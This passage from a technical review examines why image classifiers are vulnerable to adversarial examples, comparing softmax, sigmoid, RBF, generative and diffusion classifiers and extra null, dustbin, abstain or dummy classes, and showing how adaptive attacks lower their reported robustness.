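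The attacks' perturbations closely matched those the theory predicts, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weaker support than it looks, because the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two logits, and projected gradient descent follows gradients. The control, in which the network had as many dimensions as classes, is more informative because 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any perturbation budget tried.

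Every input in this task belongs to a class, so the task has no empty regions, yet the compressed networks had adversarial examples. The uncompressed network had none, although it also had to choose a class for every input.

Results from the same task may explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the input values were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 98% when strong correlations in the data made every network arrange its features in nearly the same way.

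The evidence from real images is thinner. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the logits. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the other classes' logits, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the adversarial robustness of the CIFAR-10 transformers stayed low and roughly flat. Overlap in the last layer therefore seems to influence which perturbation works more than whether one exists. Earlier layers may matter more, but these measurements don't cover them. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but do not claim that it is necessary.

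*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects superposition with non-robust features. Elimadi gave small reconstruction networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity he tried, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those levels. The result is suggestive, but the set-up almost guarantees it, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones and, by the stated settings, an attacker could change the input by at least about five times the size of a weak feature.

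### Features that continue into empty regions

The feature account can be combined with a modified form of Roos's argument. A feature has a value at every point of the input space, but its usefulness is an average over real images. Training therefore rewards a network for getting the feature right on the data, and the network extrapolates everywhere else. A ReLU network's logits are piecewise linear, so a faint texture that slightly favours "frog" in photographs may favour it far more at ten times its natural strength, a level found in no photograph. The network may also count the texture as evidence for "frog" when it is added to a picture of a truck.

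On this combined view, the "frog" region, for example, extends into the empty parts of the cube wherever the extrapolated evidence for frogs outweighs the evidence for everything else. This would help explain why separately trained networks often gave the same label to Nguyen's fooling images. It may also explain how Salvatore and colleagues could find confident examples of every class close to almost any starting image.

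Another of Wallace's experiments supports this view more directly. He took a network trained on MNIST digits, gave it pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST, and recorded which digit it assigned to each picture. A dress might be labeled an 8, for example. These pictures come from a region where the digit classifier had no training examples. Yet a new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels classified 91.04% of real MNIST digits correctly. The first network's labels for clothing must have depended largely on the same features that it used for digits.

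Nakkiran's images show that this explanation doesn't cover every wrong label, because some are accidental. He pictures an ordinary attack as moving an image partly along useful features and partly in random directions off the data manifold.

Whether an option to refuse could catch the informative attacks depends on how much they change the features' activations. Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks on superposed features to leave the data manifold, because real images don't activate the same combinations of features. Gorton and Lewis found some evidence of this in the last stage of ResNet-18, where a clean image activated an average of 126 of the autoencoder's features and one attacked with projected gradient descent activated 351. A classifier with a null class could in principle learn to reject images with so many active features. After a single step of the fast gradient sign method,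 however, the average was 128, so the number of active features would hardly distinguish those images from clean ones.

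## Classifiers that can give every class a low score

A softmax network cannot indicate that an image fits none of its classes, because its outputs must add up to one. If this constraint causes adversarial examples, networks without it should either mislabel fewer attacked images or mislabel just as many but with low confidence, so that a threshold could reject them. Low confidence would be useful, but it would not raise robust accuracy, which counts only correct labels.

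Step 1 of the argument also still holds without the rule. As long as the program returns the class with the highest score, it gives every input a label, however low that score is.

### Independent outputs

The smallest departure from softmax is to give each class its own sigmoid:

s_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k))

A sigmoid turns the logit z_k into a number s_k between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the other logits. Softmax turns logits of −8 and −10 into 88% and 12%, but sigmoids turn them into 0.03% and 0.005%. The usual loss for sigmoids, binary cross-entropy, treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Its derivative with respect to z_k is s_k − 1 for the correct class and s_k for every other class. These derivatives don't have to sum to zero, so training now affects the overall level of the logits as well as the gaps between them.

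But it does so only on the training images. Each of them still belongs to exactly one class, so the network never trains on an image for which every output should be low.

Goodfellow and colleagues put sigmoids on top of a maxout network and repeated their test with Gaussian noise. The share of noise images that scored above 0.5 for some digit fell from 98.35% to 68%. The average confidence in those errors fell only slightly, from 92.8% to 87.9%.

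Even 68% is worse than the 59.8% for softmax regression, whose outputs must add up to one. Softmax regression's average confidence in its errors was also only 70.8%. The layers below the outputs evidently matter at least as much as whether the outputs must add up to one. Having ten separate outputs also creates ten chances for a false positive on each noise image. If the outputs responded independently, each would need to exceed 0.5 on only about 11% of the noise images to produce an overall false-positive rate of 68%.

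Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, compared sigmoid and softmax outputs under adversarial attack. The experiment follows up an earlier suggestion by two of the team, Fan and Yezzi, that classifiers fail because they have "limited options". The team trained two MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 200 units. One had softmax outputs and the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other had sigmoid outputs and binary cross-entropy loss. They attacked both with the fast gradient sign method at increasing values of ε.

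The sigmoid network was less confident than the softmax network on the attacked images. It was also more accurate when ε was below about 0.1, but less accurate above that. At the usual MNIST values of ε, 0.25 and 0.3, removing the requirement that scores sum to 1 therefore lowered confidence but produced more wrong labels.

Li and colleagues explain the crossover in two phases. A weak attack mainly lowers the probability of the correct class. Under softmax, that probability has to go to some other class, which speeds up the change of label. A strong attack mainly raises the score of a wrong class. Under softmax, that score can rise only if others fall, whereas a sigmoid score can rise independently of the others.

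This explanation is incomplete. Softmax and sigmoids both preserve the order of the logits, so they produce the same label for any set of logits. The difference in accuracy must come from how the two losses shaped the networks, or from how they steered the attack. The effect on the attack could favour the sigmoid network. With softmax, the gradient of the loss puts equal total weight on lowering the correct logit and raising the wrong ones, so the attack targets the gap between them. With sigmoids, if the correct output is 0.99 and the wrong outputs total 0.001, the gradient puts ten times as much weight on lowering the correct logit as on raising the others, which can be an inefficient way to close the gap. If Li and colleagues attacked each network through its own loss, this may account for some of the sigmoid network's advantage at small ε. It would not explain the reversal, because the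 direction of a single step doesn't depend on ε.

The reversal may not mean much. The team compared only one pair of networks, and in a separate test the accuracy curves of networks that differed only in their penalty on large weights also crossed repeatedly. The drop in confidence is clearer, but part of it is a change of scale, since the same logits can give a confidence of 88% under one formula and 0.03% under the other. It would be more useful to measure how many attacked digits a confidence threshold rejects when it accepts, say, 95% of clean ones.

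Li and colleagues deliberately used a weak attack, because a strong one might have hidden the differences between their networks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), a study of 13 published defences, reports a stronger attack on a defence that used sigmoid outputs. The defence gave each class a code word of zeros and ones, trained a separate network with a sigmoid output for each position in the code, and chose the class with the nearest code word. Its designers had reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The sigmoids and the logarithms that followed them had made the gradients numerically unstable. The stronger attack bypassed both and targeted every wrong class several times, which reduced accuracy to under 5%.

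### Units that respond only near a stored point

A radial basis function (RBF) network departs further from softmax, because its scores fall towards zero as the input moves away from the stored centres. In the simplest form, a unit with centre μ gives an image x the score

exp(−β‖x − μ‖²)

where β sets how quickly the score falls.

The RBF network that made no errors on noise still misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits at ε = 0.25, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%. Softmax regression, which also has no hidden layers, misclassified 99.9% of the digits with an average confidence of 79.3%. The RBF network's advantage was much larger in confidence than in error rate, but this comparison covers only attacks that take a single gradient step.

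The same property makes RBF networks poor at recognising ordinary digits that differ from their stored centres. Suppose a unit's centre is an image of a 1 whose vertical stroke is 3 pixels wide and 20 tall. Moving the stroke one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels black and 20 white, so the squared distance from the centre becomes 40. An attack that changes all 784 pixels by 0.25 moves the image only slightly further, to a squared distance of 49. If the attack lowered the unit's score from 60.6% (the network's average confidence on clean digits) to 1.2%, the shift would lower it to about 2.5%.

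Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between precision and recall. Linear units recognise many variants of a digit but also respond strongly to unfamiliar inputs, while RBF units rarely respond to the wrong input but miss most variants of the digit they should detect. The team tried to combine these advantages using deeper networks with quadratic units, including deep RBF networks. Every model that was quadratic enough to resist attack had a high error rate on its own training set. One likely reason is that an RBF unit is almost flat far from its centre, so the gradient there provides little information about which way to move it.

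### Distances between learned features

A compromise is to compute features with an ordinary network and then measure their distances from stored points. A shifted image of a 1 can then have features close to those of the original, even though the pixels differ. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) used this design on a toy problem with three classes of points in a plane. With a threshold on the score, the network rejected large areas that contained no data and lost little accuracy.

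Li and colleagues built two output layers of this kind for MNIST. Each class has m stored patterns, and the layer computes a similarity K for each pattern, which is 1 when the image's features match the pattern and falls as they move away. The score of the class is

P = ΣK / (ΣK + m − max K)

With a single pattern, this reduces to P = K. The scores of the ten classes don't have to add up to one, and all of them can be close to zero. The width controls how quickly K falls. One version of the layer has a fixed width, and the other learns a separate width for each feature.

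As ε increased, both versions became less confident, and their accuracy levelled off well above that of networks with softmax outputs. The version with learned widths was slightly more accurate under attack but much more confident. Li and colleagues rank classifiers by both measures and call the worst combination, low accuracy with high confidence, "misleading". They put the softmax networks in this category and the new ones at least one level higher.

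They conclude that linearity and the sum rule do more harm together than separately. However, the new layers removed both at once, and they tested no version that removed only linearity. Dividing each score by the sum of all ten scores after training would restore the rule. This would change the confidence but no labels, so the sum rule could have affected accuracy only through training.

Distances between features also give weaker protection than distances between pixels. An attack limited to small pixel changes may still move the features a long way, even to the stored point of a wrong class. The study of 13 defences attacked a CIFAR-10 network that chose the class whose centre was nearest to the image's features. An ordinary attack, which followed the softmax loss, left the network with 24% accuracy. Directly minimising the distance to each wrong centre left it with less than 0.5%. If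 such a network bases its confidence on that distance, the same attack also raises its confidence in the wrong answer. Li and colleagues used a different network and an easier dataset, but this result still makes the accuracy gains they measured with a single-step attack hard to rely on.

### Fewer classes and clearer classes

Li and colleagues also varied the number of classes. They trained nine MNIST classifiers, the first on only 0s and 1s, the second on 0s to 2s, and so on up to all ten digits. They did this once with all available images and once with a fixed total of 10,000, so that classifiers with more classes would not also have more data. In both cases, robustness fell as the number of classes rose.

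This could support the idea that many interleaved regions bring wrong classes close to every image. But the two-class network was the hardest to attack, even though it has the most restrictive choice, since it must call a 7 either a 0 or a 1. The order of the digits also matters, because the first pair, 0 and 1, look very different, while later additions include similar-looking digits such as 4 and 9. Random guessing is also right half the time with two classes and a tenth of the time with ten, which makes the smaller networks look more robust under strong attacks. The trend was similar for the output layers based on feature distances, so the sum rule can't be its main cause.

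A further experiment kept the number of classes at 11 and changed what they contained. Li and colleagues trained the same design, a ResNet-50, on three datasets:

- photographs of the same scenes in 11 editing styles;
- photographs from 11 ImageNet classes;
- random noise in 11 bands of brightness, with pixel values from 0 to 23 in the first band, 24 to 47 in the second, and so on.

The network that classified brightness bands was the most robust, and the one that classified editing styles was the least. Making the bands overlap reduced robustness. All three networks had to assign every input to one of 11 classes, so the differences in robustness came from the classes themselves. As with the two plain greys, the difference between bands is spread over every pixel and points in one direction.

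Li and colleagues conclude that geometric factors such as these are the more direct causes of adversarial examples, while statistical factors magnify the problem, especially by raising the classifier's confidence in wrong answers. Their sigmoid results fit this view fairly well.

### Models of each class's images

A generative classifier replaces the question "which class is most likely?" with "how likely is this image among the images of each class?" It estimates p(x|y), the probability of image x given class y, which can be tiny for every class. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each class:

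p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(x) is the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over all the classes, so the values of p(y|x) again add up to one. If two classes are equally common and their values of p(x|y) are exp(−8) and exp(−10), the first class gets 88%, as it would from softmax. A generative classifier therefore computes the information needed to reject an image, but its output omits that information if it gives only p(y|x).

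Goodfellow and colleagues chose the MP-DBM (multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine) because it classifies ordinary digits well without a separate classifier on top, so any errors would come from the generative model itself. It misclassified 97.5% of their adversarial digits. They concluded that being generative is not enough to make a model resist adversarial examples, but left open whether another kind of generative training might help.

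Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built a more successful one. Their method, analysis by synthesis (ABS), classifies a digit by trying to draw it:

1. For each of the ten digits, train a separate variational autoencoder on images of that digit alone. Its decoder G turns a short list of numbers z into an image.
2. Given a new image x, search for the z that lets each decoder reproduce it best. The program tries 8,000 random lists per digit, then improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent.
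3. Score each digit by how closely its best drawing matches x, with a penalty for unusual values of z. Apart from that penalty and a constant, the score is −‖G(z) − x‖² / (2σ²), where σ is a fixed width.
4. Return the digit with the highest score.

An autoencoder normally has a second network, the encoder, that estimates z in a single pass. Schott and colleagues used the encoder only in training, because an attacker could fool it like any other network.

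The drawings make the scores hard to manipulate. For example, if we ignore the penalty, the best drawing of a 4 might be 2 units from the image and the best drawing of a 9 might be 6 units away. Moving the image by 1 unit changes each distance by at most 1, so the attacker must move it at least (6 − 2)/2 = 2 units before the 9 can match as well as the 4. This is close to Yang's argument about the nearest possible image of each class, except that a learned model supplies the possible images. With the penalty included, the calculation guarantees that the attacker must move MNIST test images by an average distance of at least 0.69, provided that the search finds the best drawing.

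For the confidence, Schott and colleagues add a constant η to every term of the softmax formula:

p(y|x) = (exp(αℓ_y) + η) / Σ(exp(αℓ_c) + η)

The sum runs over all classes c, ℓ_c is the score of class c, and α is a scaling factor. Suppose η is 0.01 and there are ten classes. If the two highest scaled scores are −8 and −10, the top class gets about 10% of the probability, compared with 88% when η is zero. If the highest scaled score is 0 and the rest are very low, the top class gets 92%. Adding η has the same effect as adding an extra class with a fixed score and dividing its probability equally among the ten classes.

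Schott and colleagues also tried this formula on ordinary convolutional networks and found no improvement on unrecognisable images. The formula allows an even split of 10% per class, but this helps little if the network gives such images high scores.

### How analysis by synthesis performed

Schott and colleagues tested their models with many attacks and counted a model as fooled on an image if any attack succeeded. They set separate limits on the total distance from the original image, the change per pixel and the number of pixels changed. "Binary" models first turn every pixel fully black or white.

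| Model | Clean accuracy | Total distance 1.5 | 0.3 per pixel | 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Binary network | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 53% | 22% | 34% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

These are correct labels, so ABS did more than lower its confidence. It was far more accurate than the ordinary network when the attacker was limited to a total distance of 1.5 or to changing 12 pixels. It achieved this while still assigning a digit to every image, so the forced choice remained in place.

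Its 8% under the per-pixel limit is consistent with its result under the limit of 1.5, because the per-pixel limit is much looser. Changing every pixel by 0.3 moves an image 8.4 units, more than five times as far as the other limit allows. Binary ABS did well under the per-pixel limit largely because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, and a change of 0.3 rarely pushes them past the midpoint. The same binarization raised the ordinary network from 0% to 64%.

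The smallest changes that fooled the ordinary network on MNIST were almost invisible, while those that fooled ABS often produced something between two digits that a person might also hesitate over. Schott and colleagues also started from noise and altered it to raise the probability of a chosen digit to 90%. The ordinary and adversarially trained networks reached that level on unrecognisable images, but ABS did not give such images high confidence.

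The main doubt is whether the attacks were strong enough. The search in step 2 prevents an attacker from computing gradients in the usual way, and Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given ABS an unfair advantage. They estimated gradients numerically and used attacks that need only the model's final label. They also designed an attack for ABS that repeatedly blends the image with the best drawing of a wrong digit. But this attack was not a demanding test, because it left Binary ABS with 97% accuracy at a distance of 1.5, while all the attacks together left it with 39%.

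ABS was also hard to extend to photographs. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, it classified only 54% of unaltered images correctly. Unlike an image of a digit, a photograph contains a lot of background and lighting, so a model can match most of the pixels without identifying the object. The amount of computation also grows with the number of classes. ABS needs 80,000 trial drawings per image for ten digits and would need 8 million for ImageNet's thousand classes.

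### A generative classifier that relied on its label decoder

The study of 13 defences included another generative classifier, from *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust?* (2019). For each class, the classifier encodes the image into random lists of numbers, then reconstructs the image with one decoder and the label with another. The score combines four terms, including both reconstruction errors. A separate detector rejects images whose class probabilities look unusual.

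Standard attacks had mostly failed against this combination. But only one term, the error in the reconstructed label, differed much between classes. The classifier's output therefore depended mainly on a network that predicts labels and little on the model of the image. Projected gradient descent on that term alone reduced accuracy to under 5% on both MNIST at ε = 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The randomness was also a weakness, since the MNIST model misclassified even unaltered digits 5 to 10% of the time, and an attacker could resubmit an image until the model misclassified it.

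The detector caught only 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, although they were not designed to evade it. The CIFAR-10 classifier used features from an ordinary pre-trained network. An attacker who matched those features to the features of an image from another class fooled both the classifier and the detector every time, because the detector looked for unusual scores and the attack made the scores look normal.

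None of this shows that ABS would fail in the same way, because its scores depend on the drawings. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* leaves it as an exercise for readers to find out whether the attacks also work on ABS.

### Diffusion models as classifiers

Diffusion models can generate realistic photographs, which removes one obstacle that ABS faced. Developers train them by adding random noise to images and having a network predict the noise. A network that also receives a class label can serve as a classifier. The classifier adds noise to an image, predicts that noise under each label, and returns the label with the smallest average error. For a photograph of a cat, the prediction should be more accurate with the label "cat" than with "truck".

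The firmest robustness result is a proven limit on how quickly such a classifier's outputs can change as the image changes, derived by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*. On CIFAR-10, a version that classifies noisy copies of the image has a certified accuracy of over 80% for changes with a total distance below 0.25 and over 70% for distances below 0.5. These figures count only correct labels, and no attack within those distances can lower them. But an attack that can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 can move the image a total distance of up to 1.74, more than three times the larger of those distances.

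Beyond that distance, the evidence comes from attacks. *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) compared diffusion classifiers with leading conventional ones on photographs of faces. It tested them with Square and Pixle, which need only the model's outputs, and with APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. The conventional classifiers lost much of their accuracy under all three attacks, and the diffusion classifiers kept significantly more.

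Such comparisons are hard to interpret because the added noise makes the classifier's gradients random. Attackers face the same problem with diffusion purification, which uses a diffusion model to clean an image before an ordinary, non-generative classifier labels it. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), earlier work had overestimated the benefits of purification, and one evaluation found a robust accuracy of just 16.8% after controlling the randomness. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks used by RobustBench, overestimated the robustness of diffusion-based defences. Projected gradient descent that averages over many random draws was more effective. A diffusion classifier that withstands APGD or AutoAttack might therefore still fail against an attack that does this averaging.

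Some diffusion classifiers also owe part of their robustness to adversarial training. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) found that a classifier built from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, resisted various attacks. The paper then trained the classifier further on correctly labelled adversarial images to make it more robust. We can't tell from the retrained classifier's results how much of its robustness comes from modelling each class's images.

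The computation required is also a practical obstacle. *ADBM* (2024) estimates that one robust diffusion classifier, which adjusts the image to make it more probable and then classifies it, needs several hundred times as much computation as *ADBM*'s own purification method. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found that generative classifiers do better than conventional ones when test images differ from the training data in realistic ways, but calls the amount of computation needed to run them "impractically high", especially for diffusion models.

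Choosing the class with the smallest prediction error still assigns a class to every input, including static. One could reject an image if the error is large under every label, but a nearly black image may be easy to clean up whatever the label, so a low error doesn't necessarily mean that the image shows anything.

Diffusion models can also support adversarial training, which the leading models on RobustBench use. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) used them to generate extra training images and to guide the classifier's internal features. Both made adversarial training more effective on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The diffusion model is used only during training, so it adds no compute when the finished classifier runs.

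## Extra classes tested by attackers who know about them

Step 5 of the argument is that the problem would go away if the model could decline to answer. Roos's null models seem to support this, but he attacked them only with images made for a network that never used its null class. An attacker who knows about the extra class has to make a wrong ordinary class score higher than both the correct class and the extra one.

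When a network can decline to label an image, rejecting an adversarial image can also count as a successful defence. Robust accuracy counts only correct labels, but Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines a more lenient measure called robust accuracy with detection. An image passes if the network labels the original correctly and, for every allowed perturbation, either keeps that label or rejects the image. A network can't score well by rejecting everything, because it has to label the original images correctly.

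### A dustbin filled with outside images

Two years before Roos, Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2018), in *Controlling Over-Generalization and Its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection*, made much the same diagnosis. They blamed the full partition for overconfidence on unfamiliar images as well as for adversarial examples. Their remedy was an extra output called the dustbin class, which they trained on two kinds of image:

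- outside images from another collection. For MNIST they used printed letters from A to J, and for CIFAR-10 they used photographs from CIFAR-100, leaving out the categories that resemble a CIFAR-10 class;
- blends, each the average of two training images from different classes. They paired each image with the one from another class whose features, as computed by an ordinary network, were most similar.

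The blends are close relatives of Roos's averaged digits.

The team tested the networks with transfer attacks, computed on separately trained ordinary networks. Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependable Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs) with Out-distribution Learning*, give the average share of attacked images that got a wrong label, across five kinds of attack:

| Dustbin images | MNIST, clean accuracy | MNIST, wrong under attack | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, wrong under attack |
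|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dustbin class | 99.50% | 80.82% | 90.53% | 55.59% |
| Outside images | 99.47% | 42.17% | 88.58% | 31.92% |
| Outside images and blends | 99.48% | 3.97% | 86.65% | 24.88% |

On MNIST, the blends helped most against DeepFool, an attack that moves an image just across the nearest boundary. With only letters in its dustbin, a network mislabelled 83.8% of the DeepFool images. Adding blends reduced this to 4.8%. On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement came from the outside photographs, and blends alone reduced DeepFool's success rate only from 43.2% to 40.4%.

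The improvement came entirely from rejections. The dustbin lowered ordinary robust accuracy, the share of attacked images labelled correctly, from 19.2% to 2.6% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 34.3% on CIFAR-10, averaged over the five attacks. The CIFAR-10 network also rejected 8.7% of unaltered test photographs, some of which it would otherwise have mislabelled.

### Attacking the dustbin network directly

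In a white-box test, Abbasi and colleagues moved images in the directions chosen by several attacks on the dustbin network and recorded which classes the images entered. They entered the dustbin more often than a wrong class. Images moved towards another example of their own class mostly kept their label. This suggests that the directions attacks take tend to lead into the dustbin, but an attacker needs only one path to a wrong class that avoids it, and the test doesn't show how often such a path exists.

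Abbasi and Gagné (2018), in *Out-Distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks*, report success rates for attacks on networks whose dustbin contained only outside images. They took two steps of the fast gradient sign method and counted an attack as successful only if the image ended up in a wrong ordinary class. The dustbin reduced the success rate from 91.9% to 37.4% on MNIST and from 89.2% to 49.3% on CIFAR-10. Abbasi and Gagné acknowledge that more steps can raise the success rate, though they also change the image more.

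This attack also had a poorly chosen objective. It follows the gradient of the loss, which pushes up each wrong logit in proportion to its probability. Suppose a network gives a slightly altered 4 a probability of 90% for "4", 9% for "dustbin" and 1% for the other nine digits together. The dustbin logit then gets 90% of the upward push on the wrong logits. The attack will probably make the network choose "dustbin", even if a different change of the same size would have made it choose "9".

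Abbasi and Gagné also tried a version aimed at a particular wrong class, which doesn't have this problem. It succeeded more often on CIFAR-10, at 58.9%, even though they always chose the class the network considered least likely, which is usually one of the hardest to reach.

### An extra class trained on adversarial examples

Outside images may be the wrong training data for a class meant to catch attacks. In 2017, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues trained an extra class on adversarial examples themselves. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), Grosse's group trained an ordinary network, made an adversarial version of every training image, labeled these versions "adversarial", and trained a new network on the enlarged dataset.

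Carlini and Wagner rebuilt this defence for MNIST using their own attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. They first attacked only the ordinary network. The defended network recognised 98.5% of the resulting images as adversarial and classified half of the rest correctly, so its error rate on these images was under 1%.

They then ran the same attack on the defended network, and it succeeded every time. The average distance between an original digit and its adversarial version was 2.26, compared with 2.05 for the ordinary network, so the extra class forced the attacker to change the digits by about 10% more. The defence would have looked almost perfect if it had been tested only with attacks that didn't account for the extra class.

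Keeping the network's weights secret didn't help much either. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained a defended network on each half, and attacked one network with images made for the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with an average distance of 5.3, compared with 98% and 5.1 for two undefended networks. Roos's study didn't include this kind of transfer attack.

On CIFAR-10, Grosse's defence performed poorly even when the attacker made no attempt to evade it. To catch 70% of the adversarial images, it had to reject 40% of the ordinary ones.

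The results may differ between the collections partly because MNIST digits sit in the middle of the picture, and the pixels around the edge are almost always completely black. Carlini and Wagner found that another detector worked on MNIST because attacks slightly brighten these edge pixels. On CIFAR-10, the same detector did not separate adversarial images from ordinary ones. This makes the doubts about Roos's null models more concrete, since a network could reject most attacked digits just by checking whether the edge is black.

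Abbasi and colleagues also trained their dustbin class on adversarial examples made by the iterated fast gradient sign method. On CIFAR-10, the network rejected every image made by that attack and by two related attacks. But it rejected only 14.1% of the DeepFool images, 1.5% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's attack, and 0.8% of the CIFAR-100 photographs. Like the extra class for fooling images, this dustbin class seems to have learned to recognise the traces of one method.

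Adversarial images may also produce ordinary features in the network. One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner studied compares an image's features with those of training images in its assigned class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images looked *more* typical of their wrong class than the original images did of their correct one. A null class that uses the same features would have little basis for rejecting them.

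### Abstaining with a guarantee

One answer to these failures is to plan for an informed attacker from the start. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, train a classifier together with the region in which it should abstain, and test it with versions of projected gradient descent and DeepFool adapted to account for abstention. They report better accuracy and robustness than their baseline. A stronger attack might still lower both.

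A certified defence avoids this dependence by proving that no attack within the budget can succeed on a given image. With an abstain class, the proof has to establish that

max(z_c, z_abstain) > z_j

for every wrong class j and every altered image within the budget, where c is the correct class. The correct logit may fall below a wrong one as long as the abstain logit is higher than both.

*Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* (Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, 2021) presents a defence of this kind. According to Tramèr, its certified robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 is 37% at a budget of 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. He compares it with a certified classifier that can't abstain, which is provably correct on 39% of the images at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. At 8/255, then, the option to abstain raised the share of provably safe images by four percentage points.

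These numbers are low compared with the 73.71% measured for the leading network on RobustBench, but certified figures are lower limits on robustness, while measured figures are upper limits. A certified network's real robustness may be considerably higher than its certified figure.

Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, use several abstain classes instead of one. Simply adding them didn't work well, because the network assigned all the adversarial examples to a few of them. Baharlouei and colleagues then trained the network with a method that encourages it to use every abstain class, and they report better combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy than earlier methods.

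The earlier one-dimensional example, with logits of 2x and 0, shows why one abstain class may be too few. An extra logit of 3x − 4 is highest only on the positive side, so covering the negative side takes a second abstain class, with a logit such as −3x − 4. More generally, if each logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, the region where one abstain class has the highest logit is convex in the space of those outputs, and it takes several convex regions to surround a class. Earlier layers could bend the input space so that one abstain class is enough, but they would have to learn to do so during training.

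### Dummy classes that never decline

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, use extra classes for a different purpose, to improve adversarial training. They compared four versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and found that more than 80% of the attacked test images fooled either all four networks or none. They took this as a sign that many attacked images are too hard to fit into their original class, and that trying to do so reduces accuracy on ordinary photographs.

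The DUCAT method adds a dummy class for each real class, so a network for ten classes has 20 outputs. Towards the end of training, the target for an ordinary cat image becomes 75% "cat" and 25% "dummy cat", and the target for an attacked cat image becomes 100% "dummy cat". When someone uses the network, the program converts "dummy cat" back to "cat".

A DUCAT network therefore never rejects an input. Its 20 regions merge into ten, so every input is assigned to one of the original classes, as in any standard classifier. This means DUCAT tests whether extra outputs help, but doesn't test the effect of letting a network decline to classify an input. Its evaluation also had a problem that affects null classes.

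Wang and colleagues tested DUCAT with AutoAttack, the RobustBench standard. For a ResNet-18 trained with projected gradient descent, the dummy classes raised accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs from 82.92% to 88.81% and robust accuracy at 8/255 from 46.74% to 58.61%. Improving both was striking because adversarial training usually raises one and lowers the other.

In March 2026, Yu, Feng and colleagues, in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, tested the same defence with an attack that takes the dummy classes into account, and the network's robust accuracy fell to 29.52%. The drop was smaller but still substantial when they tested DUCAT with two other versions of adversarial training, MART and Consistency-AT:

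| Adversarial training | No dummy classes, AutoAttack | Dummy classes, AutoAttack | Dummy classes, aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 46.74% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| Consistency-AT | 47.72% | 57.18% | 31.32% |

AutoAttack overstated the robustness because its goal is only to push the correct class's logit below the highest of the others. DUCAT trains the network to classify attacked cats as "dummy cat", so raising that logit is usually the easiest way to achieve this. But the program converts "dummy cat" back to "cat", and the image counts as correctly classified. To cause a real error, the attacker has to reach a class that is neither "cat" nor "dummy cat", and AutoAttack's goal doesn't specifically favor such classes.

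More computation would not have fixed this. AutoAttack used 4,900 steps, while the aware attack had already reduced robust accuracy to 32.01% after 100.

In all three cases, the network with dummy classes was less robust than the same kind of network without them. The comparison uses two different attacks, but AutoAttack's goal is the right one for a network without dummy classes, so its figures for those networks are probably much closer to the truth. DUCAT seems to have given up some robustness for higher accuracy on ordinary photographs, and the standard test couldn't detect that loss.

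Wang and colleagues assume that an attacker knows the network's weights but not which dummy class belongs to which original class, because dummy classes are converted to original classes outside the network. Hiding these pairs offers little protection, because the network learns to give an ordinary photograph of a cat a probability of about 25% for "dummy cat". Its outputs for a few unaltered photographs would therefore probably reveal the pairs.

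### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Carlini and Wagner, like Yu and colleagues, had to design an attack for a particular defence. Tramèr gives a reason to doubt some defences before anyone has found an attack that works. He proves that one can turn a robust detector, meaning a classifier that can reject inputs, into a robust classifier that never rejects. If the detector withstands changes up to ε, the classifier withstands changes up to ε/2.

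The classifier works as follows:

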